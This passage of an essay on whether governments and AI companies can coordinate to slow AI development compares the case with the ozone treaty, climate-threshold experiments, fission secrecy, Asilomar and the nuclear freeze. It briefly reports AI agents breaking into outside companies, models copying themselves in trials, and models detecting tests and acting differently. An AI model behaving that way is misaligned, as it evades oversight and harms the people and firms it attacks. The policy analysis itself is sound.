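Science was only part of the reason the protocol worked. In 1986 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, endorsed international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer ones set up a fund to help them. It started at $160 million and would rise to $240 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. In the two-player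 model, the trade rules reduced the payoff for cheating and the fund raised the payoff for cooperating.

The United States also had unusually good reasons to act. American officials estimated that the country would gain far more from avoided skin cancer than it would spend on replacing CFCs, even if it acted alone. A government that benefits from restraint whatever its rivals do faces neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Few people in Washington think the United States is in that position on AI.

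### Climate change

Scientists now know far more about climate change than the Montreal negotiators knew about the ozone hole. In 2021 the UN's climate panel said it was "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. Yet under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have continued to set records, and in January 2026 the United States left the agreement for the second time.

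Cost explains much of the contrast. A few dozen companies made CFCs, whereas almost every industry burns fossil fuels. AI resembles both, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, which ought to make regulation easy, but nearly every industry wants to use them. The equivalent of DuPont's substitutes would be AI that provided most of the benefits of AGI without the danger, and researchers disagree about whether anyone knows how to make it.

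Another explanation, from the economist Scott Barrett, is that scientists can't say exactly how much warming would set off an abrupt change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. According to Climate Central, he argues that this uncertainty gives each country an incentive to do too little, and that reducing it almost to zero would transform negotiations.

### Experiments with danger

Laboratory games have tested how much people respond to the size of a risk and to knowing where it begins.

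In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran a game in which they varied the size of the risk. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes their design. Six players each had €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the version.

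Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one group did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. "All groups should have made it," Milinski told IPS about the 90 per cent version. Some players had stopped paying in the hope that others would make up the difference.

The groups facing a 10 per cent risk acted reasonably, however. If every player paid a fair share of €20, each kept the remaining €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping €40, which was worth €36 on average. At a 50 per cent risk the two choices were worth the same, and at 90 per cent paying nothing was worth only €4. Convincing people that a risk is high therefore matters a great deal, but even at 90 per cent half of the groups failed to reach the target.

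In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg then varied what the players knew. Groups cooperated well when they knew where the danger began, even if they did not know how bad it would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where it began.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which this happens. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was 150 in one version. In the others, a computer picked it at random from a range around 150 after everyone had chosen. Before buying, the players made non-binding announcements of how much they meant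 to contribute.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the disaster. In the third row every group suffered it, although the range was only ten chips wider.

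The theory behind the experiment predicts this sudden drop. Suppose a group is about to buy enough chips to be safe wherever the threshold turns out to be, and one player thinks about keeping back an expensive chip. Doing so saves €0.95, because the chip costs €1 and pays its buyer €0.05. It also raises the chance of disaster by 1/w, where w is the width of the range, so it costs the player €15/w on average. If w is 10, that cost is €1.50 and the player should buy the chip. If w is 20, the cost is only €0.75 and the player should keep the money. The dividing line is at

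w = 15/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8.

When the range of uncertainty is narrow enough, the group is playing something like an assurance game. Past a certain width, it is back in a prisoner's dilemma, where every member has the same reason to hold back and the group ends up with a disaster that all of them would have been better off preventing.

The pledges may matter even more to diplomats. Nearly everyone kept their word when the threshold was certain, but fewer than one in five did when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. People kept their word when it was in their interest to do so. Differences in character are unlikely to explain the gap, because the students came from the same university and were assigned to groups at random.

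All the players knew that the disaster was real and knew exactly how much they would lose. They differed only in how well they knew the point at which it would begin. If governments behave the same way, showing them at what point advanced AI becomes dangerous may achieve more than persuading them that it is dangerous.

The result may not apply directly to AGI, partly because the dividing line depends on the size of the loss as well as the width of the range. In theory, players who stood to lose €30 instead of €15 could have cooperated even with a range of almost 32 chips. Leaders who thought superintelligence might kill everyone could perhaps cooperate with only a rough idea of where the danger began. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reviews earlier experiments suggesting that people contribute more when they face an uncertain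 threshold than when they face only gradual harm.

Cooperating on AI is harder than the game in other ways. The students gained nothing by getting ahead of one another, whereas a government that breaks an AI agreement might hope to win the race. The students also knew that every number in the range was equally likely. Nobody knows the odds for AI, and in similar experiments groups did especially badly when even the odds were unknown. Groups in those experiments did better when members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly.

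### What AI researchers agree on

The closest thing to a scientific consensus on AI is the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts worked on its second edition, which was published in February 2026 and chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They agreed that AI was improving quickly but unevenly, that safeguards were getting better but still failed, and that models could increasingly detect when someone was testing them. They disagreed about how likely people are to lose control of AI. They judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause this, but that the relevant abilities were improving. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies. This seemed to support the judgement that those abilities were improving, but it did not settle how likely a loss of control is.

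China, Britain and the European Union were among the report's backers. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support the second.

The United States also opposed the UN's new scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The assembly wanted a summary of the evidence every year, starting with one for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The panel cannot tell governments what to do, and its remit excludes military uses. These limits probably made the panel easier for many governments to accept, but they also keep it from addressing the questions that most divide Washington and Beijing. Unlike Adler's strategists, the panel does not have a government in Washington that wants to use its ideas.

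The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to Pugwash. Researchers including Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have met there since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines under which no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its developers about whether it could do any of these things. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that governments could verify.

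These researchers share values, a theory of the danger and a policy, so they fit Haas's definition rather well. They also meet most of the conditions that Kubbig identified for Pugwash's success: an important subject raised at the right moment, a lasting network and a search for common interests. But people who go to such meetings are mostly worried already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what those who stay away think. As with Pugwash, it is much easier to show that the scientists convinced one another than that they convinced a government.

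AI researchers are divided over how dangerous advanced AI is. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of those in the 2023 survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Most of the others gave lower odds, and some thought the risk was negligible. Even people who want to ban superintelligence expect science to settle the matter eventually, since the public statement of October 2025 would keep a ban in place until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely.

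Some of the disagreement is no longer about how capable AI will become. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but don't assume superintelligence will follow. They expect AI to advance further on tasks where a computer can check the answer than on open-ended ones, and they expect that how soon society feels the effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

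A country can do most of those things by itself. A government that improves its hospitals' defences against cyberattacks is safer whether or not its rival does the same. So if Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments have less need of an agreement to limit AI. But if Bengio and Russell are right about losing control, resilience at home will not protect a country from a superintelligence built elsewhere. Governments can find respected scientists to support either approach, and Haas would expect them to choose the one that suits them.

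According to several of the works that Hatz reviews, this lack of consensus is a major difference from the nuclear case, because Hiroshima united people about the danger of the bomb. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that people were less united than this implies. Hatz takes a more useful point from Boudreaux and colleagues, who doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement until they share an idea of what stability would mean for AI. The American and Soviet scientists shared an idea of stability in their own case, and could identify a particular weapon and explain why it would make both countries less safe.

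### Could anyone measure where the danger begins?

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk and comes under stricter rules. The threshold is precise, but nobody thinks the danger begins exactly there. Better methods also let developers get the same performance from less computing, so a threshold that is right this year would be too high the next.

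The alternative is to measure what a model can do. The red lines from Beijing take this approach, but they are hard to apply. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two fairly small models had crossed the line on self-replication, one in five of ten trials and the other in nine. But the researchers had given the models software tools and told them to copy themselves, and the models did not have to break into anyone else's computer or pay for one. Whether they crossed the line depends on whether "copy itself" means duplicating some files or surviving on the internet while people try to shut it down.

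Companies have had the same trouble with their own thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that it would seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. Their caution was sensible, but if a company cannot tell whether its model has crossed its own threshold, a foreign government will find it even harder.

Arms control has usually depended on evidence that experts from either side could check against an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of inspectors who measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. Some researchers study a model's internal workings to find out what it is doing, but their methods don't yet produce evidence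 that all experts would accept. Tests of behaviour can also mislead, because a model may detect a test and act differently.

Some thresholds seem within reach. American and Chinese researchers could agree on a fixed test of whether a model can break out of a standard closed environment, copy itself to an outside computer and keep running for a week. Both countries could run it and get a yes-or-no result. A threshold for losing control of a superintelligence is much further off, because researchers don't agree on which abilities, in what combination, would make that possible.

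Better science may also come too late. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a climate tipping point could be wrong or not appear at all, and that by the time a reliable sign appeared, there might be little left to do except adapt. AI could present the same problem, because the most convincing evidence that a model could escape human control would be a model that had already done so.

Governments could instead agree on a limit without knowing where the danger begins, as they did when they chose 2°C for global warming. This would solve part of the problem, since everyone would know what counted as cheating. But in the experiment disaster struck automatically when a group fell short, whereas a state that slightly exceeded an agreed limit on computing power might well suffer nothing unless its rivals punished it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such penalties wherever the real threshold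 is uncertain, and their model is the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. For AI, the obvious counterpart would be to stop selling advanced chips to any country that exceeded the limit. That threat would do little to deter the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

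## Can the people who build the technology start the process?

The threat of losing American chips may not deter the United States. But American companies build many of the most capable models, and in 2026 some of their leaders and employees began asking for limits.

The people who build AI have some advantages over other campaigners. They see new models before the public does, so officials can't easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. Their warnings also seem to run against their own interests, because their employers make money by moving fast.

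A joint statement can also create common knowledge among rivals. Each company may want to slow down but assume that the others do not, and a statement signed by people at all of them can correct that assumption. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading companies. Scientists in other fields have tried to restrain their own work, with mixed results.

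### Szilard and the secret of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, feared in early 1939 that Hitler might get an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had just split the uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction could follow. Szilard wanted physicists outside Germany to keep quiet about whether it released that many.

In March, experiments at Columbia University in New York showed that fission released neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who led one of the teams, disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication, and physicists in Britain were willing to do the same. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. His team had already published a similar finding, and news of related American work was also out. In April, Joliot-Curie's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and the Columbia physicists went ahead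 with their own papers. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg told the German War Office that a bomb might be possible.

One refusal was enough to ruin the plan, because the other physicists' silence achieved nothing once somebody had published. A physicist who stayed silent also risked losing the credit for a discovery.

Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi reluctantly held back a measurement that showed pure graphite would work in a reactor, and American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. German physicists tested graphite that was too impure, ruled out graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered.

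By then Europe was at war, and secrecy had become a way for one side to beat the other. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Szilard's method is therefore a poor model for getting rivals to slow down together, which requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing.

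### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

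In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

The following February, about 140 people from more than a dozen countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to lift the moratorium on most experiments and replace it with safety rules. Riskier work would need stronger precautions, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976, and scientists who ignored them could lose their funding. The accidents people had feared did not happen, and officials later relaxed the rules.

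The moratorium was short and specific, and the scientists who asked for it could carry it out by postponing their own experiments. Few of them had money at stake, as the first big genetic engineering company, Genentech, opened the year after Asilomar. Berg wrote in 2008 that a similar meeting would be harder to hold now that so many biologists work for companies.

The organisers of Asilomar also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Around the same time, the Soviet government was expanding its secret weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. So the moratorium worked among scientists who published their research, but did nothing about the military rivalry.

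### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium, and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. Nobody knew how to make one, and the scientists thought it would take at least ten years. They asked researchers not to try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and funders not to pay for attempts.

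The group included scientists at Chinese institutions, as well as Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where the limits should be, and a UNESCO advisory committee recommended a moratorium. Some chemists worry that broad limits would hold back research on individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs.

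Mirror life is an encouraging case because scientists raised the alarm before anyone could build it, let alone be hurt by it. But restraint was also easy at that stage, because no company was selling mirror bacteria and no army was known to want them.

### What AI companies and their employees asked for

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios. Its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. Anthropic worried about recursive self-improvement, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Anthropic thought slowing down "would likely be a good thing" if the world could manage it.

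OpenAI followed on 8 June, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (frontier development is work on the most capable models). In the same post, they wrote that AI might be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and they treated this as a goal.

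*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning control how fast AI advances as it takes over the work of improving itself. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

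The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, put the number at about 1,337. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It included 533 people who worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

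Most employees did not sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an estimate that the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was the most obvious absence. Some who didn't sign may have agreed with the statement, and 267 of the first signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some felt it was risky to support it publicly.

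The people who did sign held quite different views. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future without a negotiated slowdown soon, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Kingdon's account of policy windows supports Sawyer's preference for planning, since a solution has to exist before the window opens.

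Nate Soares, who wants to stop work on superintelligence, thought the statement was too soft. He wrote that if engineers argued over whether a bridge had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that a call to stop would have lost many signatures. He is probably right, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for an actual slowdown.

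The language became stronger in September. On the 3rd, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" and let third parties verify it. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, said they did not want the framework to replace government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. They left the companies to work out the limits and penalties.

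OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day. Three days later, Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, Axios reported. That day, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went beyond the July statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for development to slow down now. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the July break-ins showed what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year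 or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

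### Why AI is harder than Asilomar

| | Fission (1939) | Recombinant DNA (1974) | Mirror life (2024) | AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | A few university laboratories | Mostly publicly funded scientists | A few laboratories, years from success | Large companies, mainly American and Chinese |
| Money at stake | Little | Little | Little | Trillions of dollars |
| Rivalry between states | Intense | Left off the agenda | Little | Intense |
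| What insiders asked for | Silence | A pause in some experiments | A promise not to build it | First tools for slowing down, then a slowdown |
| What happened | Failed at first, then worked in wartime | Nearly everyone complied, and rules followed | Voluntary restraint so far | No agreement to slow down |

Berg's colleagues could stop the experiments that worried them by not doing them. But an AI company can replace a researcher who refuses to work on a model, and the companies answer to investors. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

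The money at stake makes people suspicious of the companies' motives. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, points out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. The company had also signed huge contracts for computing power. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competition.

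Whether rules protect the leading companies depends on the rules. Compulsory audits can hurt small companies most, because a large company can easily afford them. A limit on how fast the best models improve would restrict the leaders and let others catch up. Large orders for computing power don't prove that a company calling for such a limit is hypocritical, since it needs computing power to serve customers even if it builds new models more slowly.

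The companies' lobbying is harder to excuse. Alex Bores, one of the state legislators, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that opposes compulsory audits at home is not a very convincing advocate of international inspections. But the companies do not all behave alike. In June, Amodei said the government should block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body under federal supervision to test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

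In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) vouches for the sincerity of the signatories he knows. He works at Google and signed because he agreed with the text. There is no good reason to doubt him, but sincere employees do not decide what a company does.

Even a company that plans to race has a reason to call for restraint. In the two-player model, when the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a racer gets 4 if its rival holds back and 0 if its rival races too, so it gains by persuading its rival to slow down, whatever it plans to do itself. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990. Rivals should give more weight to actions that require a sacrifice. Jacob Coxon signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee and left the industry in September, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His resignation is better evidence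 of his beliefs than his signature, though it didn't slow either company.

#### Would it be legal?

American antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. An agreement to release fewer models, or to improve them more slowly, could look like an illegal agreement to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation can deter companies from cooperating even where the law would probably allow it. Until 2024, companies could rely on official guidelines that recognised the benefits of some cooperation between competitors.

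Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap work would be unsafe. The court refused to accept that competition was the danger, and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. An AI company that defended a pause by arguing that the race was unsafe would face much the same objection.

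Rivals are allowed, however, to join together to ask the government for regulation. A petition to Washington is therefore legally safer than the framework Bores and colleagues want, under which the companies would negotiate with one another. Felstead had already suggested that Congress protect some kinds of cooperation, as it does for certain joint research, when he returned to the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause. Amodei also acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need the government's help.

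The law is a weaker excuse for doing nothing at all, because a company can slow down by itself or let in outside evaluators without asking its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

#### Would China join?

No Chinese company appears among the employers on the first day's list. This is unsurprising in a petition to the US government, and it does not show that Chinese researchers disagree. But it limits what the statement could achieve, because people at American companies learned that their competitors were worried too without learning anything comparable about DeepSeek or Alibaba. By contrast, Pugwash and the warning about mirror life both involved scientists from the countries whose cooperation mattered.

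Amodei's essay may have made this harder. He promised that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and he supported continued controls on chip exports to China. That makes sense if he wanted to persuade Washington, but it gives Beijing the same reason for suspicion that the Baruch Plan gave Moscow. Asked about the essay, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate were trying to contain China.

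American officials were no more receptive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause because China would not join one, and said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium for the same reason and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. But the companies had just said that none of them could risk slowing down alone, and the law may prevent them from coordinating a slowdown.

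Bessent's objection applies to a pause by the United States alone. The July signatories wanted work to begin on a way to slow AI development in several countries at once, and the government could support that work without slowing anything in the meantime. If China refused to take part, the United States would have lost little. Opponents could reasonably reply that governments tend to use the powers they acquire. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried about slowdown schemes that would concentrate control of AI, but he signed because he thought a scheme invented during a crisis would be worse.

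## Can public opinion and elections push governments to agree?

Politicians who reject a slowdown still have to face voters, who can punish a leader for racing to build AGI but can also punish one who holds back and whose country then falls behind.

In the two-player model, voters can raise or lower the amount of distrust at which restraint still makes sense by taking points off the leader's payoff. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the limits are:

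| What voters punish | Highest chance of the rival racing at which restraint still pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Racing (1 point) | 40% |
| Holding back while the rival races (2 points) | 14% |
| Both | 29% |

In the second row, for example, restraint is worth 5 − 9q on average and racing 3 − 4q, so restraint is at least as good as racing when q is at most 2/5. The result therefore depends on whether voters fear the technology or the rival more, and whether they care enough about either to change their vote.

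### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was easy to understand, and it caught on as relations between the two countries worsened. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982, and freeze proposals won votes in eight states that November. The Democrats gained 26 seats in the House of Representatives in the same elections, largely because of a recession. The new House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one in October.

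President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze. The White House helped draft a rival Senate resolution to reduce support for the movement, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. Reagan also suggested that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders, and 39 per cent of Americans agreed in a poll for Time. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that the movement nevertheless helped push Reagan into opening talks on long-range weapons in 1982.

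*Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) notes that as many as 8 in 10 Americans supported a nuclear freeze, but about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to one. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the typical American wanted a mutual freeze but not a unilateral one. People in a Pittsburgh survey thought there was a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes, and most Americans did not expect to survive one. Yet most seldom worried about it and did nothing beyond telling pollsters that they supported a freeze. They had little sense that they could make a difference.

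Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported a nuclear freeze and lost 49 of 50 states to Reagan. The economy was growing again, and many people who liked the idea of a freeze also liked Reagan's military policies. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* describes a Gallup poll in which most evangelicals approved of those policies but said they would support a freeze under the right conditions.

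### Nuclear winter and *The Day After*

In the autumn of 1983, two events made nuclear war much easier for Americans to imagine. One was the astronomer Carl Sagan's announcement of "nuclear winter" on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine with millions of readers, before the scientific paper came out. Sagan and four colleagues had calculated that dust from the explosions and smoke from burning cities could block out the sun. In their main scenario, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosives, temperatures on land would fall to −25°C and crops would die. The article suggested that readers write to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) points out how small this remedy was compared with the danger.

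Three weeks later the ABC network showed *The Day After*, the nuclear attack film that Reagan had watched in October. Estimates of the audience range from 80 to 100 million. Freeze groups organised viewing parties, and conservatives accused ABC of spreading propaganda.

The White House also prepared for the film. In a memo in the Reagan Library's *The Day After* (2022) file, the official Kevin Hopkins warned that it could greatly affect public opinion. He advised supporters of a strong defence to agree that nuclear war would be horrifying and argue that deterrence was the way to prevent it, rather than attack the film or deny that such a war was possible. After the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz went on ABC and made much the same case.

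Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the broadcast. They found that the film had not transformed people's views on nuclear war or weapons. The one surprising change was that people rallied to Reagan. One of the researchers, William Adams, later did a similar study of *Amerika*, a 1987 television drama in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a UN flag. According to EPPC (1987), 49 per cent of people thought the UN was doing a good job before the series, and 50 per cent thought so after it.

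In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found larger effects because they asked about more than policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war was more on people's minds the second time, and more of them intended to do something to prevent it. But they also felt less able to make a difference and had less hope of surviving a war, or even desire to survive one. Many of these changes appeared in people who had not watched the film, so the publicity may have mattered as much as the film did. The Soviet Union's walkout from talks on nuclear missiles in Europe, three days after the broadcast, may also have contributed.

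The two studies are compatible, because a film can make people more frightened without changing which policy they prefer. Most Americans already supported a freeze, and viewers who trusted Reagan could see the film as a reason for stronger deterrence. Fear of nuclear war had also peaked before either event. Powell averaged dozens of poll questions and found that 40 per cent of Americans thought nuclear war was likely or inevitable in 1982, 39 per cent in 1983 and 22.5 per cent in 1991. The questions covered different periods, so the one-point fall in 1983 means little, but the averages show no jump that year.

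The film may have influenced Reagan more than it influenced the public. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, Reagan called it "very effective" and depressing. In the next lines, which are less often remembered but quoted by Mental Floss, he wrote that he did not know whether the film would help the "anti-nukes", and concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war.

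Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the events of that autumn, including the film, with a "stark reversal" in Reagan's policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect, since Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe and wanted faster research on missile defence. The film's effect is also hard to separate from that of Able Archer, which was on Reagan's mind that November, according to an adviser's recollection in the National Security Archive. Scientists' models of nuclear winter may also have influenced a leader directly. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that they had been "a great stimulus" to act, though people often remember their motives as better than they were.

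### Who made the INF Treaty?

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This went further than a freeze, which would have let both countries keep the weapons they already had.

The peace movement deserves some credit for the terms. In October 1981 more than 250,000 people demonstrated in Bonn against American plans to put new missiles in Western Europe. The next month Reagan offered to cancel those missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The administration wanted to win over European voters, and some officials liked this "zero option" partly because they expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow refused, and the first American missiles arrived in West Germany in November 1983 despite enormous protests.

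The Soviet Union changed its position after Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. The economy was stagnating, oil prices collapsed the following year, and he wanted to spend less on weapons. In February 1987 he agreed to a separate deal on these missiles without first getting limits on American missile defence. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Gorbachev's leadership explains the timing of the treaty much better than public pressure does. If voters had forced the treaty, it would probably have come around 1982 or 1983, when the freeze movement was at its height. It came in 1987, after the movement had faded. Defenders of Reagan's military build-up go further and argue that Western governments got the treaty by ignoring the protesters, since without the new missiles they would have had nothing to trade.

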